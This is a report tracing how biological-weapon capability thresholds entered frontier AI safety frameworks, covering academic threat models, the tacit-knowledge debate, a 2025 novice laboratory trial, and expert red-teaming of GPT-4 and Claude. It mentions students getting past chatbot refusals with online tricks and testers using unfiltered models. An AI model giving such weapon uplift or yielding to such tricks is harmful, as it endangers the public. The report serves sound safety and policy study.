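# Where biological capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks came from

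## What a biological capability threshold is and how its origin can be traced

A biological capability threshold is a rule that requires an AI developer to strengthen its protections once a model can give a stated amount of help towards a biological weapon. The stronger protections must be in place before the developer releases the model, and sometimes before it trains the model further. Developers publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks, policies that match protections to the abilities of their most advanced ("frontier") models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three covered biological weapons.

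The "high" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a good example. The framework grades models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model reaches "high" for CBRN if it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a CBRN threat. A model can also reach this level by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. The framework sets no separate threshold for biology, but OpenAI's rationale for the level singles out biological and chemical weapons, whose materials are easier to obtain.

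### The parts of one threshold

A capability threshold is a described level of model ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Under Anthropic's later definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, reaching a threshold means that the risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that they therefore have to be strengthened. OpenAI's sentence about basic training is more detailed. It includes an actor, a task, a baseline, an amount of help and a consequence, each of which could have been different.

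The actor is someone with a little university science and no specialist experience. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the term "non-expert" for this role. Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, classified attackers by their backing rather than their education. It expected the danger to come first from "non-state attackers", a group that includes terrorists and hackers but excludes about ten organisations with the resources of a state. A non-expert threshold marks the level at which a model significantly helps people with little training make or use a known weapon. An expert threshold marks the level at which a model significantly helps trained specialists or state programmes, usually to develop new or worse weapons. Google DeepMind listed the two thresholds separately and defined an expert as someone with a PhD or above.

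Helping non-experts increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while helping experts increases the damage the worst attack could do. OpenAI's "high" level covers either kind of help, so outsiders cannot tell from the label alone which danger a model poses.

The task in OpenAI's wording is to "create" a threat, with no mention of releasing it. Anthropic's later thresholds also cover obtaining and deploying a weapon, which takes more steps and is therefore harder for a model to help with from end to end. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, cautions that information may not be enough, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. A model could therefore meet the wording of any of these thresholds without much change in what a real attacker can do.

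The baseline is what a person could do without the model, and uplift is how much more the same person can do with it. OpenAI stated the baseline in its "low" level, where a model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. If the baseline includes whatever tools are available at the time of testing, including other AI models, it rises over time, and each new model looks only slightly better than the last even when total help has grown enormously. Because of this problem, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline in 2023, although it allowed that better defences, or wider availability of the information, might one day lower a model's classification. By May 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded, Anthropic was comparing its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI was using the tools of 2021. The Forum thought a fixed year useful but possibly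 too rigid in the long run, and left the right baseline as an open question.

OpenAI's framework describes the uplift that crosses its threshold as "meaningfully improved" and gives no number. Its mock scorecard shows how one might measure the difference. In one sample test, undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT, and the testers compare the two groups on accuracy and completeness. The scorecard has "X%" in place of results, and OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative". The Frontier Model Forum found that every member's threshold relied on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves the decision to the developer's judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found numbers in only one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerned AI research. *Intolerable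 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly suggests that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model, a test that "meaningfully improved" seems unlikely to pass.

Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, which are measures to stop people from misusing a released model or stealing its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's protections. OpenAI promised that by the time a model reached "high" it would have strengthened its security against theft, and that it would not release the model until protections had brought the risk back to "medium". At "critical" it would also stop developing the model until the risk had come down to "high". The company planned to score each model both with and without protections, and the unprotected tests would include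 versions it had deliberately trained for misuse. A model that crosses the threshold can therefore still be released with enough protection, and OpenAI listed restricting access to trusted users as a possible way to satisfy the rule. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at a Washington think tank, described such promises in a Carnegie Endowment primer as if-then commitments, under which a model with capability X must have safeguards Y in place and the developer will delay if it does not.

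### Why the trigger is a capability

A developer could tie its safeguards to something other than capability, as regulators have done with compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a United States executive order in force in 2024 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but it is a poor guide to biological danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than people expected, while many large models may be harmless. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommended using compute only as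 a first filter to decide which models need closer examination.

A risk threshold, at the other extreme, directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use such thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant as unacceptable, and a one-in-a-million risk as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work to such limits because they have long records of failures, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave the example of a company that releases a model and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that an attacker will acquire a biological weapon,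 but no one knows how to check that figure.

Capabilities fall between computing power and risk as a basis for thresholds. Testers can check whether a model troubleshoots a laboratory procedure as well as a specialist does, and the result is more closely related to danger than a count of computing operations. Koessler and colleagues still wanted companies to use risk to set capability thresholds. They proposed that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then model how an AI system could lead to harm, and set the threshold at the capability that would push the risk past that limit. They judged that companies had begun this modeling but were mostly asking whether a capability *could* lead to catastrophe, not how likely that was.

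A threshold that ignores likelihood may be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Thresholds for different dangers may also unintentionally correspond to quite different levels of risk. But a company that must estimate its own risk has a reason to produce low estimates, and a capability test leaves less room for that. Koessler and colleagues recommended basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and using risk estimates to help set them. They also noted that OpenAI's "risk" levels are really capability thresholds, because they don't specify a likelihood.

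In February 2025, Meta added a fourth type, the outcome threshold. The developer describes an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that lead to it, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum considers this another possible compromise between compute and risk thresholds, although realistic scenarios are difficult to write and test.

The choice of a capability matters to the history of the biological thresholds. The phrase about basic training came from a judgment, not a formula: somebody decided that this much help to this sort of person was too much.

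### The first three frameworks in order

The dates below cover first versions only. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the testing organisation METR, gives the dates of two experiments on biological risk, one by the research institute RAND and one by OpenAI. The table lists METR under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

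| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes a post on responsible scaling policies |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom holds its AI Safety Summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
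| 25 January 2024 | RAND publishes an experiment on AI help in planning biological attacks |
| 31 January 2024 | OpenAI publishes its own experiment on AI help in creating biological threats |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0 |
| Later in May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks of this type |

The companies have revised these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to 8 July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April. Anyone who credits an outside group with a phrase therefore has to check which version first included it.

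### Five jobs and the evidence for who did them

Making a biological threshold involves at least five jobs, so asking who wrote it is too coarse a way to trace its origin. Someone has to choose the domain by deciding that biology belongs on a short list of dangers. Someone has to supply the danger scenario, an account of how a model's help would lead to an attack. Someone has to choose the rule's form, such as an if-then promise. Someone has to choose the wording, for example "basic training in a relevant field" rather than "no scientific background". And someone has to measure whether a given model has reached the threshold.

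One organisation could do all five, but Anthropic drew on several outside groups for its first policy. An appendix sets out the company's work on misuse in sequence: threat models, then the capabilities that would raise the risk too far, then evaluations to detect them. Anthropic planned to settle the threat models and capabilities with biosecurity experts. It thanked ARC Evals for advice on the commitments as a whole, and consulted people who were writing a RAND report on protecting model weights about the security measures. Credit for one of these contributions does not imply credit for the others. For example, a biologist who spent weeks probing a model may have supplied the best evidence that the danger was real without ever seeing a draft of the policy.

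The strongest evidence of who did what is a named author or an acknowledgement, because the people who made the document vouch for it. Google DeepMind's framework names the eight people who developed it and thanks METR for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling". The thanks concern the general form of the policy, so they are not evidence that METR wrote the biological levels. A contract or other paid engagement is the next strongest evidence, because it shows that a person or firm did a particular piece of work. It usually establishes who did the measuring, but not whether the results changed any wording.

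A citation is weaker evidence of a threshold's origin. Google DeepMind's first footnote cites a British government paper, the ARC Evals post and the two earlier company frameworks, and OpenAI's text also links to the ARC Evals post. The drafters evidently knew of this work, but we can only infer what they took from it.

Matching wording is even weaker evidence, at least when the words are ordinary. An unusual phrase that appeared in two documents would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic measured risk against "search engines and textbooks" in September 2023, and OpenAI wrote "textbooks, search engines" in December. OpenAI may have borrowed the comparison, both companies may have heard it from the same advisers, or it may just be the obvious comparison.

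Publication order is the weakest evidence of where an idea came from, and the dates in the table can mislead. Anthropic's policy came out a week before the ARC Evals post, but Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing. The ideas had been circulating privately before either document appeared.

The origin of a threshold is hard to trace mainly because companies set their thresholds in private. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (December 2024) observed that companies had presented their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He was well placed to know, having helped develop the if-then idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. He also had little reason to be hostile to the companies, since he is married to Anthropic's president and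 disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He did not mean the remark as a criticism, and argued that companies that waited for thorough research might have waited for years while the models improved.

His point needs qualifying, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind each printed a short rationale beside every level, so readers do learn why the company thought it dangerous. But neither company's rationales explain how it chose that level over nearby ones, for instance why OpenAI drew the line at an introductory biology course rather than a full degree. Anthropic expected its work with the biosecurity experts to produce a written report and a series of workshops. It said it was not yet publishing the first of this work, but would share what was useful and safe with relevant parties. Anthropic did not name the experts in that passage.

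## How academic researchers described the danger: an AI adviser for a non-expert

While the companies kept their threat models private, academic researchers were publishing theirs. By June 2023, three months before Anthropic's policy appeared, several papers had described much the same scenario, in which a person with no specialist training asks a chatbot for the help a skilled biologist would give and gets further towards a biological weapon than they could alone. The non-expert thresholds address this scenario. However, the demonstration that first alarmed officials didn't involve a chatbot or biology.

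### From a specialist tool to a chatbot

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how AI tools for drug discovery could be misused. Researchers at the company, an American firm that uses machine learning to search for drugs, had never considered the question.

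Their software proposes new molecules and normally penalises any that it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, they made it favour toxicity instead, as Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) recount in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their target score. These included a well-known nerve agent, many other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than the known ones. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the run needed only open data, a little programming and a 2015 Mac.

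The output was a list of predicted poisons. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have to make the molecule and test whether it behaves as predicted. Chris von Csefalvay, in *A different shade of grey* (2022), mocked the idea that AI-designed agents were a new menace, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". An attacker who cannot make a known agent does gain little from a list of thousands of new ones.

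Officials still took the paper seriously. Ekins, the company's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, later listed the people who got in touch. White House science and security staff did so in March 2022. An invitation followed from the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons materials, and another came for a workshop connected with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The FBI also called. None of these contacts established a rule about AI models.

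The paper also describes a different danger from the one in the non-expert thresholds. The people using the software were specialists who had built it themselves, and it gave no explanations. If this danger fits either kind of threshold, it fits the expert one.

General-purpose models entered the discussion a year later. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, among them cyber-attack, manipulation and "weapons acquisition". A model would have the weapons capability if, for example, it could give usable instructions for assembling a biological weapon or significantly assist discoveries that lead to new weapons. This entry covered help with both known and new weapons, which Google DeepMind later put into separate thresholds. The paper also suggested that developers tell each other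 when a model passes "dangerous capability thresholds", but it did not say where those thresholds should lie.

The paper is only partly academic. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and the rest at universities and research institutes. It also thanks the participants in a February 2023 workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, which Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise. Company staff were therefore helping to put weapons on the list before the better-known biology papers came out. The paper offers no biological evidence for the entry, and acknowledges in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause extreme harm.

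In June 2023, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced the first published attempt to see what a chatbot would tell an untrained person about pandemics. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described the exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("dual-use" work can serve both peaceful and harmful ends). Three groups of three or four non-scientists, none with graduate training in science, had an hour to try to get GPT-4 and several other chatbots to guide them through choosing and obtaining an agent that might cause a pandemic.

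Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate agents, outlined how scientists produce them, pointed to published methods and offered ways around the students' lack of laboratory skill. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

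That conclusion goes well beyond what the class did. No group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added. Nobody attempted laboratory work. Unlike most novices, the students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and the paper relies on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling the work a qualitative classroom exercise and accepting that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They judged none of the four agents especially likely to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots had overlooked a serious obstacle to producing one of the agents.

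The paper's first recommendation was that outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk should evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3. The paper gave companies a reason to test for biological danger and used size to decide which models to test, but it did not suggest what level of ability should count as too much.

The ethicist Alex John London, in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), wrote that newer findings had tempered the early reports of danger, because models offered only marginal advantages over information already on the internet. He also thought exaggeration could be harmful, because governments that believe AI can greatly strengthen weapons programmes may decide that non-proliferation is hopeless.

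### More attackers or worse attacks

In the same month as the classroom paper, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, published *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). He began with the drug-discovery experiment and argued that biology might be more dangerous than chemistry, since some biological agents spread from person to person. He then distinguished two kinds of AI. Large language models such as GPT-4 can explain existing knowledge to people who lack it. Biological design tools, a term he introduced, learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other agents. He argued that language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse, while design tools mainly raise what he called the ceiling of harm, the worst that an attack could do.

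He set out the combinations in a grid, which assumes that nobody adds safeguards:

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Only a few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| **With design tools** | The ceiling of harm rises | The ceiling rises and more people can reach it |

The later thresholds follow the same division. A non-expert threshold covers the top right of the grid, where more people can make familiar weapons. An expert threshold covers the bottom left, where skilled people can do something worse than before.

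Sandbrink's categories match the companies' thresholds closely but not exactly, because he was classifying tools and the companies were classifying users. Each company assesses how much the same general-purpose model would help a novice and how much it would help a specialist. Sandbrink's paper gives a reason for assessing one model both ways. He expected language models and biological design tools to converge, as language models became a way for ordinary users to operate design tools, or even became better designers than the specialised software. However, universities and firms often release biological design tools openly, and a framework that governs one company's frontier models does not cover them.

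Sandbrink explained why AI might affect the number of attackers and the severity of attacks differently. The evidence doesn't show that the companies took their two-part structure from that work. The weapons entry in Shevlane and colleagues, which is a month older, contains the same two kinds of help. The distinction is also an obvious one for anyone thinking about proliferation.

### What the non-expert scenario assumes

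None of these papers sets out the scenario as a formal argument, but it depends on four claims:

1. Lack of knowledge is what stops most people who would use a biological weapon.
2. An expert advising from a distance could supply much of the missing knowledge.
3. A language model can stand in for that expert.
4. Some people want to carry out such an attack.

Sandbrink supports the claim about knowledge with historical examples. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, and one suggested reason is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working with. Sandbrink found in June 2023 that ChatGPT readily explained the point. He thought a chatbot might similarly have helped an al-Qaeda scientist and the researchers in Iraq's weapons programme. He cautions that Aum had other reasons for failing.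 ChatGPT's answer is also weak evidence that the cult would have asked the question, because Sandbrink already knew it was important. His better argument is that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can bring up a problem the user did not know to ask about.

His source for several of these cases is *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. She is also the scenario's most persistent critic. She agrees that knowledge is the main obstacle, and her employer, George Mason University (2024), reports this as her finding in a summary published with a podcast. She disagrees about what kind of knowledge it is, and therefore about whether anyone can pass it on in words.

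The claim that remote advice can guide a novice to success gets the least attention in these papers, although the rest of the scenario depends on it. If a good biologist could not do this over the telephone, a model as good as that biologist could not either. The MIT exercise did not test the claim, because the students stopped at planning.

Researchers have better evidence about whether the model can replace the expert, most of which dates from after the first frameworks. This report covers that evidence below, along with the objection it addresses.

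The thresholds leave out intent. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it. That is a reasonable way to test a model, since a developer cannot measure how many would-be attackers exist. Sandbrink thought very few people had a relevant motive, but that more may try if AI makes the task look easier, which would raise the chance that one succeeds.

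Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that intent to use biological weapons is low but not zero. Besides Aum and al-Qaeda, he pointed to public testimony to a US Senate committee that classified records hold evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically, though outsiders cannot assess that evidence. The known cases show that people with this intent exist, but there are far too few cases to estimate how common they are.

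### Whether advice is enough

The main objection concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts have overrated written instructions since the 1980s and have predicted with each new technology that untrained people would soon be able to make weapons. Her best example is a Soviet weapon that scientists designed at one institute and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant's staff had extensive written protocols and samples but could not produce it until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments.

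This is strong evidence against the claim about remote advice, because the people who failed were professionals with far better documents than a chatbot provides. It is less decisive for a small attack, because the Soviet plant was trying to manufacture at scale, which is harder than anything an individual would need to do to cause some harm.

She also argues that novices cannot recognise the serious errors that AI-generated instructions can contain. Turning a biological agent into a weapon requires producing it in quantity, keeping it stable and dispersing it, and each stage calls for different skills. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), she stressed how fragile living material is. The article reported that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned such arguments. For the opposing view, it cited Rocco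 Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had tested Claude for Anthropic and who said the models were more capable at science than he had expected.

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security makes a different argument from hers, though the two are often grouped together. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he accepts that technology has made the early steps easier. He thinks the bottleneck is finding out whether a new agent will spread outside the laboratory. That depends mostly on the environment, so nobody can calculate it from the design, however capable their AI. Developers would have to test each version, and only a well-resourced group could do that. He concludes that lone attackers and small, poorly funded groups could not produce a new agent with global effects.

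Montague calls this a theoretical model and offers it because data are lacking. It concerns new agents, so it is mainly an argument against the expert thresholds. An attacker who uses a known agent can skip the testing, though Montague answers that defenders would know the agent too and respond faster. A faster response makes a global catastrophe less likely, but a non-expert threshold also covers much smaller harms. Montague's acknowledgements thank Sandbrink, and they thank Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the classroom exercise, for "stimulating and cordial disagreements". Open Philanthropy funded both Montague's work and Sandbrink's doctorate.

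Sandbrink had anticipated part of the objection by dividing tacit knowledge into types. He expected AI to have little effect on physical skills, such as handling a pipette. But some tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that scientists could describe but don't write up, and a model might supply those. He also thought a model could help with "communal" knowledge, by which he meant knowledge spread over several fields. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the word for what a team learns by working together, which no member fully possesses and which largely disappears when the team separates. A model trained on text from many fields is a good substitute for communal knowledge in Sandbrink's sense, but for the kind Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, there is no text to train it on.

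People who find the scenario plausible now cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, many with an image, about what has gone wrong in an experiment. It comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit with which Esvelt and the classroom paper's lead author were affiliated, so people close to the original warning also produced the best-known reply to its critics. Moulange said in his interview that virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22%, the best teams about 40% and the best model of early 2025 about 45%. He said this refuted the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier, but accepted that the test cannot measure physical skill. He also said that the results had not persuaded every sceptic, and that some sceptics had never heard of the test.

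The test shows that models know more than textbooks contain, but it doesn't refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about novices, because virologists wrote the questions. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer and then act on it.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical case is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can learn demanding practical work alone, but living cultures, unlike explosives, can die if the water is slightly wrong. Accurate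 guidance from a model also doesn't show that a novice could carry it out.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Before the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence of three tasks.

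Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded at the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with no benefit and probably rule out a very large one. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

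The details don't fully support either camp. In one task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to get the materials right than those without it, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted. Yet 55% of the group without AI successfully grew human cells, a task that specialists had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People can evidently learn some hands-on skills without a mentor beside them, and video may convey those skills better than text.

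The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did not ask them to combine the steps into one project, so it did not test the later stages that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models were those of mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. By September 2026, according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), AI companies were scrambling to reduce the risk, and one safety expert feared that AI's biological abilities would soon jump as its hacking abilities had with Anthropic's Mythos model.

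The critics' strongest claim, that a model cannot supply any practical know-how, looks wrong. Their weaker claim, that good answers do not turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker, held in 2025 but may not hold for newer models. Each company would have to judge whether a 1.4-fold improvement is "meaningful".

### What reached the frameworks

The clearest link between the academic papers and company policy is ARC Evals, now METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the September 2023 post that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cited, uses biological weapons as its first example of a capability that should trigger protections. The example quotes Sandbrink's abstract on how language models might "remove some barriers encountered by historical biological weapons efforts". A footnote cites him and a 2023 paper by Esvelt and others, probably the one on the classroom exercise. In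 the post's version of the non-expert scenario, a model makes expertise widely available by taking would-be terrorists through protocols in detail.

The quotation connects Sandbrink to ARC Evals, but only indirectly to the companies. Google DeepMind also has a personal link through Allan Dafoe, who was the last-named author of Shevlane and colleagues and one of the three people who announced the company's framework a year later.

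None of the papers contains OpenAI's line about an introductory biology course. Soice and colleagues wrote about people with "little or no laboratory training", and Sandbrink about "non-experts". Google DeepMind's "non-expert" matches both, but the word is too common to prove a link. OpenAI chose an attacker with slightly more biology education than the MIT students, and the reason does not appear in the academic literature.

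The tacit-knowledge objection had less influence on the first thresholds, which are based on how much a model helps and do not require anyone to show that a novice could complete the work. The companies returned to the objection later, when the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues cite Sandbrink for the concern they were testing.

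Sandbrink still called the risks "largely speculative" in the revised version of his paper and asked for studies comparing AI with the internet. A company could adopt his scenario without settling that doubt, because a threshold commits it to act only if a model can give the help he described. The company then needs people who can tell whether a model has reached that point.

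## What hired biosecurity experts found in GPT-4 and Claude

In August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4, OpenAI began looking for outside specialists to try to draw dangerous answers out of the model, a practice known as red-teaming. Weapons were one subject among many. In February 2023 Gryphon Scientific, a small American consultancy, began similar work on Anthropic's model Claude, looking only at biology and in much greater depth. Gryphon then helped OpenAI with a controlled trial, whose results came out in January 2024. In all three cases the AI company commissioned the work and kept the most sensitive details private.

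### The outside testers of GPT-4

The main account of the first exercise is the system card, a description of a model's risks that forms part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first judged which areas were likely to be most dangerous, then approached people with experience in them. It named chemistry, biorisk and nuclear risks along with ten other fields, such as law and healthcare. OpenAI had therefore chosen biology before the testers found anything. The company admitted that its way of recruiting favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

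Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of OpenAI's testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* and reported that there were 50 in total. Each spent 10 to 40 hours with GPT-4 over several months, and most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour. OpenAI thanked 41 outside testers by name but did not list their fields, and it said that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans.

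Press reports identify a few of the people who tested GPT-4 on weapons. One was Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, which confirmed in *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) that OpenAI had paid him. Another was Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies how AI could lead to unintended conflict. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mentions others with expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. None of the weapons testers in these accounts was a biologist. OpenAI did recruit people who knew about biorisk, but the published record doesn't show who they were or how long they spent.

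The testers had early versions of GPT-4, including some without the safety training of the public model. They put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but obscure information quickly and present it in terms a non-expert could understand. It thought this would most help individuals and groups without formal scientific training.

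That is close to the attacker in the "high" level that OpenAI published nine months later. But the system card contains no levels, and OpenAI did not suggest how many hours saved would be too many. OpenAI also reported that many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained errors that would delay an attacker, and that longer answers were more likely to be wrong. It wrote that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker would still need controlled materials and equipment.

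White's account is more alarming. He told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested a new nerve agent and, once he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, had found a place to make it. But OpenAI reported that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, and its published example of a chemist using GPT-4 with extra tools starts from a leukaemia drug. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's statement covered only the model without tools, or if OpenAI didn't count suggesting a molecule as engineering one. Either way, the output was only a prediction, as in the 2021 drug-discovery experiment.

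Kahn spent about ten hours with the model. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin, though she found the detailed, procedural style of the answers a little new. She was assigned to military security more than biology, so her view is weak evidence about the biological findings. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, who was not describing his own tests, noticed that the published findings went no further than acquiring materials. They did not show the model guiding a user through development and distribution, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and other sceptics expect most attackers to fail.

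The comparison with search engines is the closest this work comes to an experiment, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or testers, and Gaulkin reported that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. The testers also chose their own questions and may have favored ones that suited a chatbot. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher who led the weapons testing, explained the lack of examples as an attempt to inform well-meaning readers without informing dangerous ones. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, praised OpenAI for publishing as much as it did but warned that companies testing their own products feel pressure to hide bad results.

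### Gryphon's questions for Claude

Gryphon's work for Anthropic was narrower and more systematic. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023, is the fullest account of it. Casagrande wrote that Anthropic had approached the firm. The staff he assigned had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity.

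The experts began with a rubric of several dozen questions that covered the whole route to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it, and concentrated on the points where a would-be attacker would lack critical knowledge. They asked each question at least ten times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The model made frequent mistakes and sometimes invented answers, but it got almost every question right at least some of the time, and a few of the critical ones nearly always.

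How worrying this is depends on the user, because an expert who sees ten answers can pick out the good one, but a novice may not be able to. Casagrande said that experienced scientists could learn about stages their training does not cover, and that people with less training could get help with choosing an agent and with laboratory problems. One member of the team, who had held a research post in a laboratory that studies a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged the model's advice on common problems with that virus to be at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. The team did not watch a novice try to follow the advice.

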